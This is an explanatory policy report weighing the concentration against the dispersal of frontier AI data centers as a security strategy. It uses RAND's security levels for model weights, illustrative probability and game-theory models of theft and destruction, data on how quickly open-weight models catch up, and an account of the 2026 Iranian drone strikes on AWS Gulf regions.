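# Concentrating or dispersing frontier AI compute as a security strategy

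## What is protected, from whom, and what can be concentrated

Developers train and run the most capable AI models on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A developer with one million chips could put them all on a single campus, with one fence, one guard force and one set of power lines, or put 100,000 on each of ten campuses in different regions. A missile, blackout or fire could stop all of the developer's work if it struck the single campus, but only a tenth of it if it struck one of the ten. However, spreading the chips out may give a thief ten campuses to break into instead of one, each with its own staff, suppliers and network links.

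The concentrated strategy places frontier compute (the chips for the most capable models, and their buildings, power and networks) in a few heavily defended sites. The dispersed strategy spreads it over many sites, far enough apart that one event cannot disable most of them. Here, a site is one data center campus with its own perimeter, staff and utility connections. Until recently, the choice between the strategies was mostly commercial. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and governments now have a stake in the choice too.

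### Which work needs the weights

A thief targeting such a site most wants the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. In its study of how to secure weights, the research organization RAND (2024) singled them out because they are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training, yet cost little to use afterwards.

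Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of thirteen Nvidia H100 chips. A campus with 100,000 of these chips has room for more than 7,000 copies. But a terabyte is a lot to smuggle out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize a file of that size or pass it on in conversation, and that moving it over a network unnoticed is hard.

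Different kinds of work need the weights to different degrees:

- Training produces the weights. The training site holds the complete current version throughout, along with saved snapshots.
- Inference means running the finished model to answer queries. Every group of chips that does this normally holds a full copy, so a developer that answers users from ten regions has full copies in all ten.
- Internal research covers experiments on the trained model, such as further training for a special purpose, and everyday use by the developer's own staff. The chips need a full copy. The people mostly do not: RAND found that most uses require no free access to the complete weights, so staff can work through software that makes copying difficult.
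- Experiments on small models need no frontier weights at all, and can run on any chips.

RAND adds the case of a customer that runs the model on its own premises, which puts a full copy in another organization's building.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference benefits from being close to users, because distance adds delay, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. This makes the weights harder to guard, because inference has the strongest commercial reason to spread out and each site that runs it needs a full copy of the weights.

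Like model weights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train are worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study to cover them. They are held in code, documents and researchers' memories, and a researcher can give one away in a short conversation. Heavily guarding the chips does little to protect these techniques, so the argument over sites is mainly about weights and hardware.

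### Theft, sabotage and destruction

Security engineers sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

Theft of weights violates confidentiality. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can undo the copying. Sabotage violates integrity if an attacker secretly changes the weights or training data so that the model misbehaves later, and availability if an attacker wrecks the cooling. Destruction, whether by missile or flood, also violates availability, even if the chips are undamaged. Brookings notes that the loss of cooling, electrical transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

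Measures against destruction can conflict with measures against theft. A spare copy of the weights in a distant vault is an excellent defense against destruction, but it is also one more copy that can be stolen. Nor does a spare copy give a developer that has lost its only campus anything to run the model on. Dispersing chips therefore mainly protects the ability to compute, while keeping weights in few places mainly protects their secrecy.

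### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts would-be thieves into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the full definitions of these categories, including the people, time and money behind each operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
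| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but legitimate access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

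By RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, or most of their attempts, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most attempts. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, which requires, among other things, keeping weights on a completely isolated network. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, and others thought no defense would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The rows for SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed judgment.

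The scale also covers only part of the siting question, because RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded integrity and availability. A campus could meet SL5 and still stand idle for months after its substation burned down. The ranking of attackers also does not apply to destruction, since a group with cheap drones and no skill at espionage can do great damage.

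### Campuses and tenants in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table gives its November 2026 estimates for the four campuses with the most power. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling, and computing capacity is given as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Campus | Owner | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
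|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three campuses is uncertain, but their approximate size is not in much doubt. Together they hold nearly a fifth of the 15.1 GW that Epoch AI counts across 96 sites. Their share of the world total is smaller, because the database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

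Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. In 2026, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's total computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 alone now has about two-thirds of that.

OpenAI plans to both disperse and concentrate its compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI listed seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program, with more than 9 gigawatts planned between them, though only Abilene was running. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that OpenAI added another supplier, TensorWave, in November for 457 MW over six years. In August, OpenAI had signed a 20-year lease on a single 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, which Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*,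 describes as the largest such project yet announced. If completed, that campus will have more capacity than the seven Stargate sites combined.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents nearly all of its computing capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts its minimum commitments to cloud companies at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic also uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and has arranged for five more sites through the cloud company Fluidstack. Those sites range from 168 to 430 MW, which is small compared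 with New Carlisle. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now also plans data centers of its own.

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls this spread deliberate. The motive seems to be supply more than security. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that sites with permits and a large power connection are scarce, and that a developer with several partners can build on several at once.

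### Four separate counts

"Concentration" can refer to the number of sites with chips, the number of copies of the weights, the number of companies involved or the number of governments with power over them. People arguing about siting often switch between these meanings, although a developer can change each number largely independently of the others.

The number of chip sites is the easiest to see, but the count can mislead. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center. OpenAI's Abilene and Shackelford campuses in Texas are two sites by that rule, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) shows that they are only 20 km apart. A fire at one would probably not affect the other, but a regional blackout or an air raid could affect both, so they may count as one site for those hazards.

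A developer doesn't have to distribute copies of its weights the way it distributes its chips. With twenty sites, it could keep its frontier weights at two and use the other eighteen for smaller models. Conversely, a single campus can hold thousands of copies, some of them on poorly guarded machines. RAND advises developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls. A developer with many campuses can follow much of this advice because it concerns copies rather than chips.

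A count of campuses would miss how many companies are involved in each one. At Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites, the developer TeraWulf builds and owns the data center, and Fluidstack rents it and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. A separate company, set up for the purpose, buys the AI chips for Anthropic's program and leases them to it. Google can take over the building lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Several organizations are therefore involved in one site, though not all of them will have access to the building. Conversely, one company can own and run dozens of campuses with the same management software and administrators.

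Finally, compute can be concentrated in one jurisdiction. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites are in five states but under one federal government. Building abroad lets a developer avoid a power shortage at home, but Brookings warns that the host government may lawfully compel it to hand over data or change its operations. The host may also gain leverage over the developer if the investment is too expensive to move. Staying at home does not guarantee security either. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but it cautions that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against targets inside its borders.

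### The case for each strategy

The argument for concentration starts with theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model weights and can take it from the least protected site. Strong protection requires vetted staff, constant guarding, inspection of every device, and specialists who have dealt with foreign intelligence services, who are scarce. A developer may be able to provide all this at one site but not at ten. A single campus also makes it easier to follow two of RAND's most urgent recommendations, which are to keep the weights in fewer places and to give fewer people access to them. Theft is irreversible, whereas a company can rebuild a ruined data center, though at great expense. A large single site also makes it easier to train a more capable model, so the developer gives up less for security than it would in most industries.

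The argument for dispersal is that guarding a gigawatt campus cannot make it safe. Nobody can hide one, since Epoch AI finds them in commercial satellite images. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, jamming and air defense as possible protections, but doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Security staff also cannot prevent a regional blackout. If an attack or blackout disables one of ten distant campuses, the developer loses a tenth of its chips and keeps working with the rest, while a developer with only one campus has to wait for new buildings, transformers and chips. A developer can also disperse its chips without putting its most valuable weights at all ten campuses.

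## How the number of sites changes the odds of theft and of destruction

Adding sites that hold the model's weights makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one copy. It also makes destruction less likely, because an attacker has to disable every site.

### One site or all of them

Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any given site that holds a full copy. This figure is illustrative, as are the other probabilities and budgets in the calculations that follow. The site gets through the year safely with a probability of 98%. If a second site is equally safe, and a break-in at one makes a break-in at the other neither more nor less likely, both get through with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. For n such independent sites, each with an annual risk p:

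chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site independently has a 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 2% for one site, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. Ten sites for one year carry the same risk as one site for ten years. To bring the total for ten sites down to 2%, the developer would have to cut the annual risk at each site to about 0.2%, a tenth of the risk at the single site.

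By contrast, adding sites lowers the chance of losing all of them. If each site has an annual chance q of being put out of action for a long time, and sites fail independently, the chance of losing all n sites in the same year is qⁿ. At q = 5%, a developer would lose all its sites in one year out of 20 if it had one site, one year out of 400 if it had two, and one year out of 8,000 if it had three.

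The average loss, however, doesn't fall. Each of ten equal campuses holds a tenth of the chips and has a 5% chance of destruction, so the expected share of compute lost is still 5%. This is true for any number of equal sites, whether or not they are independent. Dispersal changes how the losses are spread out. A developer with one campus loses everything in one year out of 20 and nothing in the others, while a developer with ten loses at least one campus in 40% of years but more than two in only about 1%. Dispersal therefore works like insurance, and its value depends on how badly the developer needs to avoid a large loss.

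### How much capacity has to survive

Few developers would be satisfied if only one of their ten campuses survived. Engineers call a system k-out-of-n if it works as long as at least k of its n parts do. The table gives the chance that fewer than k of ten independent campuses survive the year, again assuming an illustrative 5% risk at each. For comparison, a developer with a single campus has a 5% chance of losing it each year.

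| Campuses the developer needs, out of ten | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 9 | 8.6% |
| 8 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.0003% |

A developer that runs one training job across all ten campuses and needs every one is eight times as likely to be interrupted as a developer with one campus. If it can spare one campus, it is still more likely to be interrupted than the single-campus developer. Dispersal clearly reduces the risk only if the developer can spare two, which means building ten campuses when it needs eight and buying 25% more chips than it needs.

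Until they are needed, the spare chips can run experiments that the developer is willing to drop in an emergency. A company that answers users' queries can also reduce its need for chips when it loses a campus, by slowing or rationing its service. *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) similarly measures damage as the amount by which a system's performance falls below demand. By that measure, losing a campus does no damage if the others can still meet demand.

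### Causes that reach several sites at once

All of this assumes that the sites are independent, which is a strong assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely correct. They discuss the 13 root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book, which is meant to work as long as one of those servers does. A fire at one has almost no bearing on the others, and storming every building would take close to 13 times the effort of storming one. But a software flaw present on all of them would let an attacker break into all 13 with hardly more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting a single server were enough to subvert the whole set, having many servers would help the attacker.

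Engineers call a system parallel if it works as long as one part works, and series if it fails when any part fails. The servers are a parallel system against fire and a series system against corruption. A developer's campuses are likewise parallel for computing, which can continue at any surviving campus, and series for keeping the weights secret, because a theft from any one campus exposes them.

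Shared causes have opposite effects on the two. Suppose that the 2% risk of theft at a single site is made up of a 1.5% risk from flaws common to all the developer's sites, such as a hole in its management software, and a 0.5% risk peculiar to the site, such as a corrupt guard. If the common flaw exists, the thief already gets in with one site, and nine more make no difference. Only the 0.5% multiplies:

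chance of theft = 1 − 0.985 × 0.995ⁿ

With ten sites, the risk of theft is then 6.3% instead of 18.3%. The amount that dispersal adds to this risk therefore depends mostly on how much of the risk is local.

Adding sites lowers a developer's risk of losing all of them to destruction, but not below the risk from causes that threaten every site together. If such shared causes carry a 1% annual risk and each site separately faces a further 4%, the annual probability of losing everything is 5.0% with one site, 1.2% with two and 1.01% with three. A faulty update to the cooling controls at every site would be a shared cause, as would an order from a single government with power over them all.

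A developer could weaken the link by running different software at each site, which would help it stay online but make theft easier. If ten different systems each had a 1.5% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk of theft would rise back to about 18%, because the thief needs a flaw in only one of them.

Sites can also tend to fail together without sharing a cause as definite as a software flaw. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for this kind of shared risk, applying it to two intrusion detectors that may both miss the same attack. The chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failure plus their covariance, which measures how far the conditions that are bad for one are also bad for the other. In some experiments on software, the covariance was much larger than the product.

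This could happen to data centers in a war. Suppose that one year in ten brings a war in which every site has a 50% chance of destruction, and that the other nine years bring no danger. Each site still has an average annual risk of 5%, but the chance of losing both of two sites in the same year is 2.5%, compared with 0.25% if the risks were independent. A developer that needs five of its ten campuses falls short in 3.8% of years, instead of 0.0003%. That is only a little better than the 5% for a single campus. The risk is lower if the enemy has few missiles, because each one it fires at one campus leaves fewer for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about distant servers and an attacker with limited resources.

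### When the defense budget is fixed

The formula for theft assumes that each added site is as well defended as the first, so total spending on security has to grow with the number of sites. Guards, inspections and vetted specialists may be too scarce for that. Suppose instead that the developer divides a fixed budget D evenly among n sites, so each gets d = D/n. An attacker with effort a picks one site and succeeds with probability a/(a + d), the attacker's share of the total effort spent there. Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function.

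With a = 1 and D = 49, the risk is 2% with a single site, 9.3% with five and 16.9% with ten. The attacker makes only one attempt in each case, so the whole increase comes from weaker defenses at each site. To hold the risk at 2% with ten sites, the developer would need a budget of 490. If the attacker instead spread its effort evenly over the ten sites, it would have a 2% chance at each and an 18.3% chance overall, the same as in the model without a budget.

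These results depend heavily on how much a small advantage in effort matters. *Choosing what to protect* gives each target a "contest intensity", which reflects how effective the technology is. In the usual formula, this is an exponent applied to both the attacker's and the defender's effort. If both efforts are squared, and the budget is reset so that one site still has a 2% risk, ten sites have a 67% risk. With square roots instead, the risk for ten sites is 6%. Nobody knows which exponent fits a state intelligence service targeting a data center, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

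The fixed-budget argument is also weaker when sites can share defenses. A secure server design, or software that stops staff from copying weights, costs a lot to develop but can then protect every site equally well. If the developer spends 30 of its 49 units on shared protection and divides the other 19 among ten sites, each site has a defense of 31.9. The risk of theft is then 3.0%, compared with 16.9% when all 49 units are divided. If only 10 units are shared, the risk is 6.7%.

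*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) draws the same general distinction between defenses that protect one site and defenses that protect them all. In its baseline case, spending on one site has no effect on any other. Powell then lets the defender also pay for border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. A developer's security software and designs can likewise protect every site, but it must pay for fences, guards, inspections and the vetting of extra staff at each one. The argument about dilution therefore depends partly on what share of good security a developer can buy once and use everywhere, which is hard to know for the highest levels of protection.

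### What happens when the attacker adapts

Attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest site, and game theorists have studied this difference. Much of their research concerns terrorism and infrastructure, so its results apply to data centers only where the assumptions fit.

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who must choose between building more identical elements and protecting the ones it has. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all the elements or over a chosen few. A contest success function gives the probability that each attacked element is destroyed, and the damage is the demand that the system can no longer meet. A developer deciding between another campus and better air defense faces a similar choice.

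With the earlier budget of 49, spreading the defenses over ten campuses instead of one makes theft about eight times as likely but leaves the average destruction almost unchanged. An attacker destroys 2% of the compute on average when there is one campus, and also 2% when there are ten and it spreads its effort over all of them. If it instead puts all its effort into one of the ten, it succeeds 16.9% of the time but destroys only a tenth of the compute, so the average loss is 1.7%. This result holds only if the contest is mild. With squared efforts, the thinner defenses raise the average destruction from 2% to nearly 7%.

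In *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, Levitin and Hausken distinguish general protections, which work against both attacks and accidents, from special ones, which work against only one of the two. A reinforced building might resist both a drone and a storm, while an air-defense battery does nothing about a storm. A second, distant campus helps in either an attack or an accident, which favors redundancy when a developer doesn't know which danger to expect.

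Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, suppose that the defender wants to make the cheapest successful attack as expensive as possible, and that the cost of attacking a component rises in proportion to the money spent on defending it. If one unit of defense adds one unit to the attacker's costs, a budget of 49 makes theft cost 49 from a single site, but only 4.9 from one of ten equally defended sites. Destroying all ten still costs 49. In a series system, where one successful attack is enough, the defender should therefore spend on the cheapest target until it is no longer the cheapest, because spending elsewhere doesn't raise the minimum cost of theft.

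Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that some attacks, including those by computer, may cost the attacker almost nothing. Their model, in which defenses work by raising the cost of an attack, describes defenses against such attacks poorly. It also leaves out k-out-of-n systems that need more than one but not all of their components, such as a developer that needs seven of its ten campuses. The model is best suited to expensive physical attacks on systems that need either every site or only one.

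The most relevant theorems come from a model that Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, explains and that Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) published in full. A defender allocates resources among several locations. An attacker sees the allocation and strikes one location, choosing the one with the highest product of its value to the attacker and the chance of success. The defender doesn't know how the attacker values each location, and no amount of money makes any of them perfectly safe. Under these assumptions:

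- Defending one location makes attacks on the others more likely. A location can even be "too secure", in the sense that the defender would do better to weaken it and draw attacks away from something more valuable.
- It can be best to leave a less valuable location with no defense at all.
- One central authority allocates defenses better than separate owners do, because each owner ignores the attacks that it diverts to the others.
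- As the number of locations grows, the defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets stays bounded.

The last result matters most for siting. If every new campus receives a full copy of the weights, each one adds a valuable target, which is the bad case for the defender. If only two of twenty campuses hold frontier weights, a thief has only two valuable targets, but an attacker who wants to destroy chips still has twenty.

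The two kinds of attack also differ in whether it helps to divert the attacker to another site. A developer with one huge campus and several small ones gains if strong defenses at the large one divert missiles to a small one, but diverting a thief there doesn't help, because the copy at the small campus is just as valuable. The thief can therefore choose the weakest site, and security above that site's level is largely wasted. Bier finds a similar waste in US homeland-security grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money regardless of its risk. A program meant for the cities in most danger grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

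The finding on central control is relevant to developers that rent from several cloud companies, though the incentives differ slightly from those in the model. In Bier's model, each owner bears the full loss from an attack on its own location. When a thief steals weights from a rented site, the developer bears most of the loss, so the cloud company has too little reason to pay for security unless the contract requires it.

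Two of Bier's assumptions are open to doubt. Bier assumes only one attack because an attempt might expose the attacker or exhaust its resources. That is plausible for a raid or a recruited insider, but less so for hackers who can probe ten networks in the same week. Bier also assumes that the attacker sees the defenses perfectly, and finds that the defender then does better to make its allocation public. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows more than the attacker about its own weak points. For such a defender, extra protection at a vulnerable site makes the site safer but can also reveal the weakness.

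### Setting one loss against the other

The table compares the illustrative figures for theft with those for the loss of every site, assuming each site has a full copy of the weights. The figures for destruction are from the earlier case, in which there is a 1% annual risk of losing all sites together and a further 4% annual risk of losing each one separately.

| Sites | Theft, independent sites | Theft, mostly shared flaws | Theft, fixed budget | Loss of every site |
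|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.3% | 16.9% | 1.0% |

On these numbers, a second site lowers the chance of losing all compute by 3.8 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by at most two points, so it is worth adding unless a theft would do about twice as much damage as losing all compute. A third site lowers the chance of losing all compute by only another 0.15 points. If the sites share most of their flaws, the third is worth adding when losing all compute would be at least three times as bad as a theft. If the sites are independent, the loss would have to be about thirteen times as bad.

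Two things could change this verdict. First, a developer that must keep, for example, 80% of its capacity gets little from a second site but a lot from a tenth, as the k-out-of-n figures showed. Second, the theft columns are based on the number of sites that hold full copies of the model, not the number that hold chips. A developer with chips at ten sites and full copies at two therefore stays in the second row for theft, while getting most of the protection that ten sites give against destruction. Dividing a model so that no single site holds all of it would lower the risk of theft further, because a thief would have to break into several sites.

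### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights lose value each month as other models catch up. The easiest comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once one of these is as good as the stolen model, the theft gives the thief little extra capability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, using an index of test scores that stays comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were 71 to 130 days behind at release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar averages of about three months in October 2025 and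 four in May 2026.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking, which is among the more dangerous abilities a thief could acquire. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag for two slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

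The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate. A fair estimate is therefore that stolen weights stay useful for three to ten months from the model's release.

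This can considerably reduce the expected loss from theft. Suppose that a model's value to a thief falls linearly to zero over the six months after release, and that the theft is equally likely at any time in the first year. On average, the thief gets a quarter of the weights' value at release. If the developer discounts the loss accordingly, the benefit of adding a third or a tenth site needs to be only a quarter as large to justify the added risk of theft.

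But a quarter may be too low. Thieves can choose when to steal a model, and the best time is before its release. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief inside the network could gain the private lead on top of the public one. A few months can also make a large difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the four-month gap of early 2026 was about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and if progress speeds up, the same number of months will bring a larger difference. The damage done with a stolen model in its first weeks also remains after a free equivalent arrives.

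Most importantly, a thief's access keeps its value even as each stolen file loses it. Developers keep replacing their weights with better ones, and a thief who has recruited an administrator or planted hardware in a data center can take each new model. The most capable attackers on RAND's scale plan operations over several years, longer than any single model is likely to stay valuable, so they are presumably after lasting access. Because stolen weights lose value, a developer can safely send a model to ten sites once open-weight models have matched it, but it should count the full harm of theft for its newest weights.

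## Missile and drone strikes on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, showing that the danger of one war destroying several sites in the same year was real. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating against neighbors that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had one region (a geographic cluster of data centers) in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of facilities with their own power, cooling and networking, so that customers can keep working in one zone when another fails.

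### The strikes of March 1

Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's first notice, which described "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". The fire department had shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS expected reconnecting the zone to take several hours. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover the zone's data.

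AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. In Bahrain, a zone lost power even though the drone had missed the building.

The outage disrupted rented servers, file storage and databases, which in turn disrupted three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that many backup plans failed because customers had relied on a second zone in the same region. AWS had left it to them to set up backups farther away. After the strikes, AWS told customers to restore their systems in Europe, the United States or Asia. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data out of the country, so they had to wait.

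Iran said it had chosen the Bahrain site because of AWS's work for the US military. Its Fars News Agency wrote that the attack was meant to identify the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The strikes may have done little to disrupt military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the military keeps its more sensitive workloads in facilities inside the United States, though some contractor data may have been affected.

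Kahn also notes reports that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the war. The two Gulf regions were general-purpose clouds rather than frontier AI campuses, but an enemy could apply Iran's reasoning to any campus that runs a model for a military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving commercial data centers a military role.

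The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Kahn's broader statement that they are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict is doubtful, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion.

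### Repeated attacks and a failed recovery

Iran kept attacking the same places. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard then threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports another strike a day later. In April, a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline. On April 30, AWS warned that neither region could support customers properly and that repairs would take months. It had stopped billing those customers, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

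A ceasefire began on June 17 and collapsed in July. The Revolutionary Guard then fired cruise missiles at an AWS site in Bahrain in retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction, and said it had "destroyed" the site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no further effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere. *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, an OODA Loop brief, says independent satellite images support the claim that two data centers were damaged, though not necessarily that they were destroyed.

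On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had stayed online on March 1. AWS said that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. It promised no further news about Bahrain until early 2027, so customers there entered December without a date for the region's return.

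The July attack may matter more than the first one for decisions about where to build data centers. In a long war, a repaired site becomes a target again, but estimates of recovery time usually assume that the danger has passed when repairs begin. A developer with all its chips in such a place might reasonably decide not to rebuild there until the war ends.

### Why the zones failed together

AWS places the zones of a region many kilometers apart, but within 100 km of each other. The upper limit comes from the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a zone 100 km away takes at least one millisecond. Many databases wait for a reply from the other zone before they confirm a change, so that both zones hold the same data. A program that waits for each confirmation before making the next change can therefore make up to 1,000 changes a second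 at 100 km, but only 50 at 2,000 km.

Even when zones are this close together, a fire, a burst pipe or a failed substation rarely affects more than one of them, but an air campaign covers a far larger area and can hit several. The two regions were also close enough for the same missiles to threaten both. Abu Dhabi is about 430 km from Bahrain's capital, Manama, and analysts usually put the range of Iran's longer-range missiles at about 2,000 km.

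The right distance between two sites therefore depends on what the developer wants them to survive.

| Event | Approximate reach | What a second site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | One building | A separate building with its own power |
| Flood or local power fault | Up to tens of kilometers | Higher ground or another substation |
| Failure of a whole power grid | Hundreds of kilometers or more | A different grid |
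| Air campaign by a regional power | About 2,000 km in Iran's case | A place out of range, or one the attacker has no reason to hit |
| War between major powers | Intercontinental | Distance alone is not enough |

Political distance can protect a data center just as physical distance can. Amazon's region in Mumbai is less than 2,000 km from the Iranian coast, but Iran had no reason to attack India. Two sites far apart can also face the same threat if they have the same owner. The Revolutionary Guard chose its targets partly by company, so a customer using Amazon servers in both the UAE and Bahrain relied on two sites that Iran wanted to hit for the same reason. Christian suggests keeping the main system with one cloud company in the Gulf and the emergency copy with another in Europe, but warns that recovery plans spanning several regions are expensive.

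AI developers can keep distant backups more easily than banks can, because model weights don't change with every transaction. A training run periodically saves a snapshot, which the developer can copy to another continent without slowing the training. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Such a copy would prevent the kind of permanent loss that AWS's customers suffered.

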